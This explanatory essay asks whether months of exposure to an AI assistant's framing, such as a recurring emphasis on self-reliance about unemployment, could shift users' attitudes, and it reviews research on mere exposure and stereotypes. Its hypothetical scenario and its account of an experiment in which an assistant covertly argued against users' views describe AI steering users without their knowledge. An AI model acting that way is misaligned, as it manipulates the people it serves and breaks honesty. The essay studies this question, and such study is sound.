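# Can repeated exposure to an AI assistant's framing shift users' attitudes over months?

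## What exactly is being asked?

In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like something more because they encounter it repeatedly, without any reward, argument or new information. Psychologists have studied the effect closely since the 1960s, mostly with simple things such as nonsense words, shapes, faces and tunes. It might also occur with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one assistant can talk to the same person every day and present a subject in much the same way each time.

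Suppose a bookkeeper talks to an AI assistant every morning for six months, or roughly 180 times. She asks about a difficult manager, her pension, and the news that a local employer is cutting staff. Whenever job loss comes up, the assistant focuses on what the individual can do, such as retrain, save or move. It seldom mentions public help for the unemployed and never tells her what to think of it. None of its answers is false. The question is whether, after those six months, she sees unemployment differently than she otherwise would have, and if so, whether the repetition caused the change.

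She is invented, but her habit is no longer rare. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, in polling by the research group Epoch AI and the survey firm Ipsos. With that many near-daily users, even a small average shift would reach a lot of people, so the size of any effect matters as much as whether there is one.

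### What counts as mere exposure

The strict sense of "mere" goes back to the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who proposed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude to a thing. By mere exposure he meant only that the person is able to perceive the thing. He opened with a newspaper story about a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag. By the professor's account, the other students went from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship, although the person in the bag, as far as the story goes, had done nothing to win them over.

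Zajonc separated exposure itself from the things that usually accompany it. He pointed out that research on contact between racial groups had looked at prolonged interaction, cooperation and mutual dependence, so nobody could credit its results to exposure alone. He had a similar complaint about advertisers, who say they believe strongly in exposure but nearly always show the product next to something attractive.

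An assistant seems more like these mixed cases than like the bag. Each time the bookkeeper encounters the slant, she also gets a useful answer, which is a reward. If she comes to like the assistant or its way of putting things, that may be entirely because it helped her, not because of repetition.

The slant is a frame, meaning a choice of emphasis, wording or comparison that presents a topic in a particular light. Here the emphasis is on what individuals can do for themselves. A frame doesn't require a false statement or a stated opinion. It also has no fixed form, which makes repeated exposure to it hard to study. Someone can hear the same tune ten times, but the bookkeeper never reads the same answer twice. Only the emphasis recurs, and it is far from obvious whether that counts as "the same thing" in Zajonc's sense.

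An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a musical genre, a group or a policy. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group or category are typically like. The two often occur together, but not always. The bookkeeper might believe that people who have been out of work for a year usually lack skills, which is a stereotype, and still feel warmly towards them.

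Researchers can ask about an attitude directly or try to infer it indirectly. An explicit answer is what a person reports, usually as a rating on a scale. An implicit association is how strongly a person links a category with good or bad, inferred from how fast they respond in a sorting task. In such a task, the bookkeeper would use two keys to sort words on a screen as fast as she could. In one round, she would press the left key for words about unemployment and for pleasant words. In another, she would press it for words about unemployment and for unpleasant words. If she is consistently faster when unemployment shares a key with unpleasant words, researchers infer that she links unemployment with something bad.

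Her rating and her response speed can disagree. She may give the generous rating because it seems the decent one to give, or she may sincerely hold the generous view after thinking it through, while an older association lingers. Response speed is harder to adjust for appearances than a rating, but a difference of some milliseconds is weak evidence of how she would vote, and one measure can change without the other. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) treated the two separately in a 12-week study of recommended electronic music, and it makes sense to do the same for assistants.

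### Four things that might change

"Shifting attitudes" can cover at least four outcomes. The bookkeeper might come to like the assistant more. She might come to like a wording or a topic, so that "upskilling", which she once found ugly, starts to sound normal and then rather good. She might come to believe a claim, for instance that most people who retrain find work within a year. Or she might change her support for a policy, for instance by wanting the government to spend less on unemployment benefits.

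Users' affection for an assistant, their policy views and their vocabulary can change independently. Many people are fond of a colleague whose politics they ignore. A study that finds rising affection for an assistant therefore doesn't show that users' policy views have changed. Users may also have adopted the assistant's vocabulary even if a study finds no change in their policy views.

Mere exposure in the strict sense gives grounds to expect only the first two, liking for the assistant and liking for a wording or topic. In the standard procedure, as Zajonc (2001) describes it, a person repeatedly meets an object and the researcher records whether the person comes to prefer it. The preference can appear even when the person was not aware of the object. This procedure doesn't test whether a familiar sentence seems truer. The tendency to judge a statement truer after meeting it before is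 called the illusory truth effect, and the evidence for it comes from separate experiments. Policy support is even less closely connected to mere exposure, since it also involves money, party loyalty and self-interest, and someone can find the phrase "basic income" pleasant but object to paying for one.

A second difficulty is that mere exposure does not by itself predict whether attitudes will move toward the assistant's slant or away from it. Suppose the assistant often brings up universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody, and each time remarks on how much it would cost. If the remark works as an argument, the bookkeeper should turn against the idea. If mere exposure is at work, she should, if anything, like the idea more, because she keeps meeting it. She may instead warm to the complaint about cost, since she keeps meeting that too, but the hypothesis does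 not specify which of the two is the object. Anyone who uses mere exposure to explain a shift *in the direction of the slant* has to say why the slant, and not the topic, became familiar.

### Exposure, argument and content the user asked for

Unlike mere exposure, persuasion by argument doesn't depend on repetition. An argument gives a person a reason or a piece of information, which she can weigh and then accept or reject. It can persuade her the first time she hears it, and by the tenth, little in it is new to her.

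An assistant's frame falls somewhere between the two. The bookkeeper learns something the first time she reads that the state pays for evening courses, but by the fortieth time she learns nothing new. If her views have changed after six months, the first week might account for the whole change, and the repetition over the other 25 weeks might have had no effect. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the information itself, researchers would have to hold the content constant and vary only the dose, meaning how many times and at what length people encounter it.

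Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of argument in the main field experiment on assistants, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had an assistant argue against users' own positions on universal basic income in passing, without telling them, during conversations about something else. They call this method stealth persuasion. In overt persuasion, the whole purpose of the conversation is to change the user's view on a stated topic. Both methods involve reasons, so neither is mere exposure in Zajonc's sense, although stealth persuasion over many weeks comes closer to what the bookkeeper experiences.

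It also matters whether she sought the content out. She does so when she asks for the best case for cutting benefits, but her exposure is unintended when she asks for help with a household budget and the reply includes a line about self-reliance. Researchers can infer a good deal about what people already thought from the content they seek. Someone who asks about benefit cuts every week may well have favoured them in January, so if a June survey finds that heavy askers favour cuts, their views may have led them to ask, rather than the reverse. Unintended exposure is less prone to this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an assistant that mentions unemployment only when it fits the conversation will mention it most to people who already talk about jobs and money.

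### How to read an effect size

Studies of attitudes use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers are spread. Suppose five people rate unemployment benefits from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and each picks a different number. The average is 3, and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of those distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 1.4.

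If a slanted assistant raises the average rating by 0.14 points in a large group with this spread, the effect is 0.14 divided by 1.4, or 0.1 SD. The average would rise by that much if one person in seven moved up one step and the other six didn't move. An effect of 0.5 SD would be 0.7 points, as if seven people in ten had moved up a step. Real questions can have a similar spread. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used for basic income, 0.49 points is 0.36 SD, so one SD is about 1.4 points.

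The size of a shift in standard deviations depends on how spread out the group's answers are. In a group with half the spread, the same 0.14-point shift counts as 0.2 SD. Some reviews report a correlation, written *r*, instead of standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.2 SD and an *r* of 0.3 to about 0.63 SD.

Estimates also have a margin of error. If researchers report an effect of 0.10 SD with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.18, their data fit reasonably well with any true effect in that range. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect but does not show that there was none, because a small study can easily miss an effect that a large one would detect. With enough participants, even a shift too small to matter will be statistically distinguishable from zero.

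None of this arithmetic shows what caused a shift. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants use the new assistant for four weeks. On five-point scales, the average rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90, and average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42. Every participant was using the assistant, so there was no comparison group to show whether the rise came from mere exposure, in which people warm to a thing as it becomes familiar. Participants were also earning money for completing tasks on the assistant, and they may have become better at getting good answers. The story of the student in the black bag also lacks a comparison, since it includes no second class without such a student.

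A control group deals with this. Researchers randomly assign some people to the slanted assistant and others to one without the slant. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and news events during the study can affect both. If the groups' attitudes differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the slant caused the difference. To isolate the slant's effect, the control group needs to use an equally helpful assistant for the same number of months. A comparison with people who use no assistant would mix that effect with the other effects of daily use.

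Many people in the treated group may never encounter the treatment, as happened with 40% of them in the eight-week experiment. Researchers usually count them anyway and report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received it. For example, suppose 100 users are given the slanted assistant. If 60 of them encounter the slant and shift by 0.10 SD, and the other 40 do not shift, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD.

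Dropping the 40 would make the two groups less comparable, even though it looks fairer. The 60 who met the slant are probably those who ask most about jobs and money, and the researchers cannot simply pick out the matching 60 in the control group, because the assistant there had no slant. Also, 0.06 is the right number for estimating what would happen to a company's users if it changed its assistant, because some of those users would never bring up the subject either.

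The 0.06 SD effect is the wrong number for the bookkeeper because it includes the 40% of people who never encountered the slant. Dividing by 0.6, the share who did encounter it, gives 0.10 SD for that group, provided that the assignment changed nothing for the rest. That figure still averages people who encountered the slant once with people who, like her, encountered it every morning.

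## What does repeated exposure do to liking?

Zajonc first argued for the mere-exposure effect from word counts, and then turned to experiments. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 82% of the pairs, the word most students chose also appeared more often in print. The pattern also held for vegetables. High-school students in the American Midwest rated corn and potatoes, which farmers grew by the million tons, about twice as highly as cauliflower and broccoli.

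These patterns don't show which way the influence runs. As Zajonc pointed out, people may grow many roses because they like roses, or they may like roses because so many are growing. To find out, he had to control how often people encountered something.

### Words, characters and faces

Zajonc tested 72 people one at a time and told them the study was about how people pronounce foreign words. The 12 words were made up, and each had seven letters. Each person saw two of them 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once, and never saw the last two. Each showing lasted about two seconds, and the person said the word aloud every time. Zajonc then said that all 12 were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each meaning was. Some invented words sound nicer than others, so he rotated them, and a word that one person saw 25 times was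 new to someone else.

All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them 5, 10 or 25 times than from people who had seen them twice, once or never. If exposure made no difference, each word would have an even chance of this result, and all 12 would show it about once in 4,096 tries.

Saying a word 25 times also makes it easier to say, which might have explained the result. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that looked Chinese, which people couldn't pronounce and only had to look at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. He then used yearbook photographs of male students and asked people how much they thought they might like each man. Of the 12 faces, 9 got higher ratings when they were shown more often.

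Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 1 exposure to 2 raised ratings about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, because ten more exposures would add almost nothing to the rating of a word that a person had already seen 1,000 times.

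If the bookkeeper had met the word "unemployment" 1,000 times before she began using the assistant, another 180 exposures would multiply her total by 1.18. By the logarithmic rule, her liking for the word would rise by about 7% of what a new word gains in going from 1 exposure to 10. A phrase she first met through the assistant could gain far more if the rule holds up to 180 exposures, but Zajonc tested only up to 25.

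However, repetition did not increase liking for faces in any of four later experiments by Jason Chow of Vanderbilt University and colleagues, reported in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022). In each experiment, 50 younger and 50 older adults saw 24 faces a varying number of times, waited five to ten minutes, and then rated those faces along with 24 new ones. Both age groups preferred the younger faces, so the ratings were sensitive enough to register a preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike somebody based on a face, or that the effect may be shrinking as researchers test it more widely.

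### How large the effect is, and where it peaks

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled the results of 208 experiments on mere exposure in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, or about 0.54 SD. An effect that large on the bookkeeper's view of unemployment benefits would be serious. But Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) point out in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* that in most of this research people started out with no feelings about the things they saw, and hardly anybody is neutral about unemployment.

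Szpunar and colleagues also summarise when Bornstein found a stronger effect. It was larger when people encountered several different things mixed together than when they encountered one thing repeatedly. Brief exposures, fairly few repetitions and a delay before the rating also strengthened it. Liking often stopped rising after about ten exposures. The delay result mildly supports expecting an effect over months, while the levelling-off suggests that most of it would arrive in the first weeks.

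Bornstein also found that the effect was stronger when people did not remember having seen the thing before. In a 1980 study, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed each of a set of polygons at people five times, for a thousandth of a second each time. They later showed each old polygon next to a new one. People preferred the old polygon 60% of the time but picked it as the familiar one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

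Fox and Burns, however, ran three experiments in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* and found no effect for things people failed to recognise. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect* (2012), people liked the melodies they had heard most often more than the others and also recognised them better, so recognising something doesn't rule the effect out. The bookkeeper knows she has been reading the assistant's answers, but she may never notice that they share an emphasis, and it is hard to say whether that emphasis counts as something she recognises.

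A newer meta-analysis looked at the whole curve of liking against exposure. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, drew 268 curves from 81 articles and found that the typical curve was an inverted U, in which liking rises with the first exposures, peaks and then falls. A simple formula for such a curve is

liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures, a is liking at the start, and b and c are positive numbers. While n is small, the bn term dominates and liking goes up. The cn² term grows faster and eventually wins. The peak comes at n = b/2c, and at twice that number liking is back where it began. If b were 0.1 and c were 0.0025, liking would peak one point up after 20 exposures, and all of the gain would be gone after 40.

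Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls, an inverted U, for every kind of visual material but not for sound. Studies of music may therefore be a poor guide to AI assistants, whose answers most people read on a screen. Porcaro and colleagues, for example, tested whether people who listen to electronic music for weeks come to like it more. Even if they do, the number of repetitions that still raises liking for a tune could already be lowering it for a piece of text. The music result would then overestimate how much months of reading increase liking.

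Text from an assistant also differs greatly from the shapes, faces and single words used in much of the visual research. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for exposures shorter than ten seconds and for those longer than a minute, but an answer that takes half a minute to read falls between those ranges.

### Listening closely and listening in the background

Liking for music does follow an inverted U under some conditions, as Szpunar and colleagues showed by varying how much attention people paid. Each of 40 students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music, two of them twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear and tried to ignore it while they tracked certain words in a story played in the right.

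The close listeners' liking, rated on a seven-point scale, rose until 8 hearings and then dropped. After 32 hearings, they liked the excerpts no more than music they had never heard. The background listeners' liking was still rising at 32 hearings.

The effect also depended on the material. When Szpunar and colleagues used bare sequences of five to nine piano tones and had the close listeners count the tones, those listeners' liking hardly changed, even after 64 hearings. Background listeners still came to like the sequences a little more. A third experiment played similar sequences on six different instruments, and close listeners again had to name the instrument. Their liking again followed an inverted U, but a shallow one that peaked at four hearings. Their lowest and highest average ratings were 3.54 and 4.07, compared with 3.50 and 4.65 for the orchestral music.

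The drop at 32 hearings is limited evidence about exposure over months, since the whole session lasted about 40 minutes. Hearing the same 15 seconds of Haydn 32 times in that span is tiresome in a way that hearing it once a day for a month might not be. In 1924, according to Zajonc, Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. Liking for the classical records rose, while liking for the jazz did not change. The timescale is similar to the bookkeeper's, but Zajonc had doubts about the music studies of that period because the experimenter was usually the students' own teacher, who often let them know his preferences beforehand, and students could hear one another's opinions.

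The bookkeeper is a bit like both groups in the orchestral experiment. She reads closely because she wants the answer, and the emphasis on self-reliance comes with it, as the music came with the story. If that makes her a background listener, she may never get bored of the emphasis. The comparison is loose, however, because Szpunar's background listeners were trying to ignore the music, while the bookkeeper uses every sentence she reads.

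Some people talk to an assistant aloud, so its voice may become familiar too. In *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, Mavromati and Paterson (2025) tried to replicate the effect with human voices. They had 238 students listen to spoken sentences. Compared with new voices, students liked a voice less after hearing it 2 or 5 times and more after hearing it 8 times. This is the reverse of the pattern for the orchestral excerpts. Mavromati and Paterson suggest that a half-familiar voice is unsettling. A companion study with single words had 88 participants, too few for any firm conclusion.

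### Why repetition might raise liking

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of how repeated exposure affects liking, and they lead to different expectations about an assistant that somebody uses every day.

Zajonc thought that people and animals are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades after encounters that do no harm. He cited the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who had watched young ravens fly up to a high perch at the sight of a strange object and stare at it for hours before coming closer. To look for this effect in people, Zajonc measured their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they watched invented words on a screen. Their reaction to a word shrank with each showing until about the seventh or eighth, then stayed level. Much later, in *Mere Exposure* (2001), he described the process as a kind of conditioning in which people learn to associate the thing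 with the absence of harm.

Zajonc argued that animals and people tend to turn towards new things to check for danger, not because they are attracted to them. He cited work by Albert Harrison, who measured curiosity in one group of people and liking in another. The words, characters and faces that the first group explored most were generally the ones the second group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69.

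A rival explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Repetition makes a thing easier to process. On one version of the theory, this ease is pleasant in itself, and the pleasure makes people like the thing more. Bornstein and his colleague Paul D'Agostino proposed a version with an extra step, in which people notice the ease, look for a reason, and attribute it to the thing itself. If they are deciding how much they like the thing, they conclude that they like it.

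This extra step has some odd consequences, at least one of which experimenters have observed. Szpunar and colleagues describe a study in which people judged shapes they had seen before as brighter when asked about brightness, and as darker when asked about darkness. The extra step would also explain why the effect might be weaker for things people remember. Someone who knows she has seen a shape twenty times can attribute the ease to that and allow for it.

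Two further experiments support a role for fluency. *Mere exposure effect* (Willems and Van der Linden, 2006) varied the quality of pictures and found that earlier exposure influenced people's responses less when the picture was sharp, presumably because people expect a sharp picture to be easy to see. *Motormouth* found that having people move their tongues removed the exposure effect only for words, and having them hum removed it only for tunes. Silently saying a word or humming a tune seems to be part of what gets easier with repetition.

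The version with the extra step does not easily explain the orchestral music results, though. People who heard an excerpt a few times remembered it better and liked it more, when remembering it should have limited their liking. The theory also does not easily explain the results of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014). In all six experiments, people's liking for letters, invented words and abstract images increased more when they mentally rehearsed them between showings, which presumably made them more aware of what they had seen.

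Neither wariness nor fluency explains well why liking falls in the second half of the inverted U. The two-factor account, which the psychologists Daniel Berlyne and David Stang developed in the 1970s, adds boredom. As people get used to a thing, it feels safer and they like it more, but they also grow bored with it, and the boredom eventually outweighs the gain. Liking should peak sooner for simple things than for complicated ones because there is less to learn. That fits the close listeners, whose liking peaked at 4 hearings for short sequences of tones and at 8 for orchestral music. But *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (2017) predicted that more listening would increase liking for complex music and reduce it for simple music, and found that it increased liking for both. It is also hard to predict when, or whether, boredom will set in. Szpunar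 and colleagues mention experiments in which liking for artworks fell after five showings, and others in which 80 or more showings of something produced no decline.

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that people's liking for an item depends on how much it stands out rather than on how many times they have seen it. In a typical experiment, some items appear more often than others, which makes the frequent ones stand out. In their first experiment, 100 American adults watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking was 0.30 for items that appeared nine times, 0.05 for those that appeared three times and −0.28 for those that never appeared. People also said that the frequent items stood out more, and in a statistical comparison this explained more of the rise in liking than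 ease of processing or unease did. That comparison is only suggestive, since liking an item may lead people to say it stood out. Mrkva and Van Boven checked for this reverse path and found it weaker.

Another of their experiments tested whether liking depends on how many times an item appears or on how often it appears relative to other items. Some participants saw an item nine times alongside others that appeared once or three times, while other participants saw it nine times alongside items that appeared 18 or 27 times. People liked the item more when it appeared more often than the others, and the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, the bookkeeper's 180 mornings matter less than how often she encounters other framings. An emphasis on self-reliance would have little effect if her newspaper and her sister brought up public help just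 as often.

The accounts' predictions differ most for things people encounter very often, things they recognise, and things they disliked at first.

| Account | Met very often | Recognised | Disliked at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading wariness | Liking rises, then levels off | Recognition makes no difference | Liking rises if the thing was only strange and does no harm |
| Fluency, pleasant in itself | Liking rises as long as processing gets easier | Recognition makes no difference | Liking rises |
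| Fluency, credited to the thing | Liking rises less once people know why it feels easy | Smaller rise, or none | Liking rises if people take the ease for liking |
| Two factors | Liking rises, then falls, sooner for simple things | No particular prediction | Liking rises while strangeness wears off, then falls |
| Salience | Liking depends on how often competing things appear | Recognition is no obstacle | Small rise, no change, or a fall |

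Montoya and colleagues concluded that none of the models available in 2017 adequately explained their curves. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that misplaced fluency mainly explains the effect for bare shapes and tones, while learning followed by boredom mainly explains it for richer things such as real music. An assistant's answers surely belong with the richer things.

### Things people dislike to begin with

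Repeated exposure does not reliably make people like something unpleasant. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell various odours in several sessions spread over time. All of the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones were rated more pleasant. The unpleasant ones stayed as unpleasant as before, and the very pleasant ones did not improve either, perhaps because they had little room to. Mrkva and Van Boven cite three earlier publications that also report larger gains in liking for neutral and positive things than for negative ones.

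The salience account could explain this. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, repetition raised liking, but it also pushed ratings away from the neutral middle of the scale, from an average distance of 1.02 points for items that never appeared to 1.18 for those that appeared nine times. Both effects raise ratings of things people already like, but they work against each other for things people dislike, so repetition makes the dislike worse if the push to the extreme is stronger. Zajonc's account also allows for that outcome, because he expected exposure to improve liking only if nothing bad accompanied it. He wrote that people would be more put off by a thing each time it appeared with something unpleasant.

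In music, however, repeated exposure can increase liking for unfamiliar or dissonant sounds. Zajonc describes a 1953 study in which listeners found unfamiliar rhythms unpleasant at first, liked them better after several hearings, and became indifferent after still more. *Atonal Music* (2019), a review of research on music without a home key, reports that familiarity can raise liking even for dissonant pieces, and suggests that listeners gradually learn what to expect.

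The cause of the dislike may explain the difference. A strange rhythm is unpleasant partly because the listener can't follow it, and hearing it again helps with that. Familiarity doesn't make a bad smell less unpleasant. The bookkeeper's distaste for "upskilling" is probably closer to the first case, since the word was new and clumsy, and she may well get used to it. A lifelong supporter of generous unemployment benefits who notices that the assistant keeps steering her towards self-reliance has a different reason for her dislike. She understood the emphasis the first time and disliked what it meant, so repetition won't remove the cause.

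## Does exposure change stereotypes about groups?

In most mere-exposure experiments, people rate the same things they have just seen or heard. A stereotype applies to a whole category, which consists mostly of people they have never encountered. The bookkeeper may read about dozens of unemployed people in her assistant's examples and news summaries, but her politics depend more on what she thinks of the millions of other unemployed people.

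A person can easily come to like one member of a group without changing their view of the group. A tenant can grow fond of her landlord and still think landlords are greedy, because she treats him as an exception.

The usual experiment is badly suited to testing whether liking spreads, because it compares ratings of familiar things with ratings of new ones. If liking for the familiar faces in Zajonc's yearbook experiment had spread completely to young men in general, the unseen faces would have gained just as much, and the ratings would not have differed. To detect spreading, researchers need to show some members of a social group to one set of participants and none to another, then have both sets rate members they haven't seen. It also helps to have participants rate something unrelated, since exposure might simply put them in a better mood. To study stereotypes, researchers also have to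 ask what participants believe about the group, not only how much they like its faces.

### From familiar faces to strangers

Baum (1971), in *Favorability as influenced by frequency of exposure*, had 80 white students in Nebraska rate yearbook photographs of ten Black and ten white college seniors on an 11-point scale. Half of the students then saw each photograph ten more times, for two seconds each time, while the other half printed the alphabet upside down. When everyone rated the photographs again, the students who had seen them the extra times had become more favourable than the others.

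Baum hoped to learn about integrated housing and schools, but his students never rated a face they hadn't already seen, so their opinion of Black people in general may not have changed. He had also chosen the photographs that other students found most neutral from a pool of 80, which excluded the faces likely to provoke a strong reaction.

Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, did test for spreading, though with Chinese characters and random polygons. They flashed each item for five thousandths of a second, too briefly for people to make it out. They showed 75 students five items five times each, another 75 students 25 items once each, and 55 students none. The exposed students then rated 15 items from 1 to 5. Five were items they had been shown, five were new items of the same kind, and five were of the other kind, such as polygons for students who had been shown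 characters.

Students who had received the repetitions rated everything higher, even the kind of item they had never been shown. Across the two exposed groups, the average rating was 3.03 for old items, 2.94 for new items of the same kind and 2.56 for the other kind. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant. The usual test compares old items with similar new ones, so it would have shown no effect even though liking had risen for all the items. Something similar could conceivably explain, at least partly, why Jason Chow found no effect with faces, since his participants also compared old faces with new ones.

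Good mood may explain some of the spreading. In a first study, Monahan and colleagues asked 74 students to pick the drawing of a face that matched how they felt, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (smiling). Those shown a few characters repeatedly averaged 2.75, against 2.26 for those shown many characters once each. Monahan and colleagues think the pleasant feeling carries over to whatever comes next. A feeling that vague would slightly raise a person's ratings of every group without changing her preference for one over another.

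In *Mere Exposure and Racial Prejudice*, Zebrowitz, White and Wieneke (2008) found that liking also spreads from familiar faces to similar new ones, even though faces have a social history that characters and polygons lack. White participants who looked at a series of Asian faces in quick succession later gave higher ratings to a different set of Asian faces. In a second experiment, flashes of Black faces too brief to notice raised liking for other Black faces. This is the best evidence that exposure alone can improve reactions to strangers from a group. Both experiments measured how likeable faces looked, not what participants believed about the group.

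Exposure to one group can also worsen attitudes toward another. Smith, Dijksterhuis and Chaiken noted that white Americans mostly meet other white people. For *Subliminal exposure to faces and racial attitudes* (2008), they showed white participants either white faces, too briefly to notice, or nothing. Those shown the faces were more prejudiced on explicit and implicit measures. Their attitudes toward Black people had worsened, while their attitudes toward white people had not improved. A final experiment found this effect only among participants who already had strong attitudes toward white people.

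A general good mood can't explain that result, because it should have improved attitudes to Black people as well. The result fits better with Mrkva and Van Boven's evidence that liking depends on how often a thing appears relative to its competitors. It calls for some caution, though, because Fox and Burns found no exposure effect for things people failed to recognise, and Smith's experiments and Zebrowitz's second one relied on flashes that people couldn't consciously see. If the result holds, an assistant could worsen someone's view of a group by hardly ever mentioning it. For example, if all its examples of hard-working people had jobs, it might worsen users' views of unemployed people without ever criticising them.

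### When every appearance carries a message

Outside the laboratory, people usually see faces in context, such as with a caption, a uniform or a news story. Perlman and Oskamp (1971) tested whether context changes the effect of repeated exposure, using pictures of Black and white people in favourable, neutral and unfavourable settings. For instance, they photographed the same person dressed as a priest or as a prisoner. Repetition made the favourable and neutral pictures more attractive and the unfavourable ones less attractive. But Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, point out that the decline was smaller than the rise and wasn't statistically significant.

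Perlman and Oskamp took their result to mean that the exposure effect was harder to produce, and less general, than Zajonc had suggested. Zajonc and his co-authors disagreed. They thought the costume both gave a bad first impression and repeated an unpleasant message at every showing, so they designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

In that experiment, 96 women at the University of Michigan looked at portraits of Chinese men from a 1936 *Who's Who*. Half heard at the start that the men were distinguished scholars and scientists, and the other half heard that they had committed serious crimes. Within each half, some women heard nothing more, while others heard the man's supposed field or crime, such as botany or arson, every time his face appeared. Each woman saw two of the men 25 times, others less often and two not at all, and then rated all 12.

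The "criminals" started lower, but when no crime accompanied the pictures, their ratings rose with exposure much as the scientists' did, so a bad first impression alone didn't stop the effect. When the women heard the crime every time, the overall rating hardly changed. The more often the men appeared, the women rated them less good and less honest but more handsome, and liked them about the same.

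The women's ratings of the men's honesty depended on the message, while their ratings of the men's looks depended on exposure. For stereotypes, this difference matters more than the average across the scales, because honesty is something people believe about a person. But the women judged individual men, and weren't asked what they thought of criminals or Chinese people as groups.

One accidental finding does bear on attitudes toward the group. To practise with the scales, the women first rated a yearbook photograph of a white American student they had never seen. They rated him higher on liking, goodness, looks and honesty than any of the Chinese men, including the "scientists" who had appeared 25 times. Zajonc and colleagues suggested that he was a relief from boredom after 86 similar slides, or that the women were prejudiced. Contrast with the other slides probably played some part, since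 the same photograph had scored a point lower on liking in an earlier study, when it appeared among other American students. But if prejudice was involved, 25 showings had not been enough to cancel its effect.

Nonverbal behavior on television can also affect viewers' racial bias. *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior* (Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady, 2009) examined 11 popular American television shows. Characters' facial expressions and body language were more negative towards Black characters than towards white characters of the same status. Viewers who watched clips with this pattern showed more racial bias than viewers who watched clips with the pattern reversed, even though they couldn't identify the pattern.

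Both kinds of clip included Black and white characters, so the difference came from how others treated them rather than from familiarity with Black faces. Of these experiments, this one most resembles the bookkeeper's situation. The same slant recurs from scene to scene without any character having to say anything about race, just as her assistant never says anything against the unemployed.

### Songs about a group, and songs from it

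When music changes people's views of a group, the lyrics seem to be the main cause. Greitemeyer and Schwab (2014), in *Employing music exposure to reduce prejudice and discrimination*, ran three experiments in which people listened to songs with either pro-integration or neutral lyrics. After the pro-integration songs, people expressed less prejudice in two of the experiments. They were also less aggressive towards a member of another group in one experiment and more helpful towards such a person in another. The effects did not depend on how much people liked the songs or how the songs affected their mood and arousal, so Greitemeyer and Schwab attribute them to the lyrics. If they are right, the songs changed attitudes through persuasion rather than mere exposure.

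Comparing lyrics across different songs leaves some doubt, because the tunes differ too. *Effects of prosocial lyrics and musical production elements* avoids this problem by using a song composed for the experiment. The 136 participants heard it with prosocial or neutral lyrics and in an electronic or unplugged arrangement, with the same melody and harmonies throughout. Listeners felt the most empathy when the prosocial lyrics came with the unplugged arrangement, so the arrangement affected how well the lyrics worked. The experiment looked at emotions and helpfulness, not views of any particular group.

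Words can shift attitudes in either direction. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals the powerful psychological impact of song lyrics*, a meta-analysis found that lyrics had a medium-sized effect on attitudes. Songs promoting equality were associated with less prejudice and better attitudes towards women, while songs that objectified bodies were associated with worse ones.

*Music Listening Evokes Implicit Affiliation* (Vuoskoski, Clarke and DeNora, 2017) comes closer to testing the sound of a culture without a message about it. In the study, 61 people heard one track of either Indian or West African popular music, then did a sorting task that measured their implicit preference between Indian and West African people. Listeners who scored high on empathy tended to prefer the group whose music they had just heard. But one track is not repeated exposure. The task also compares two groups,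 so a listener could get the same score by liking one group more or the other less. Because the 61 people were split by music and again by empathy, the result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

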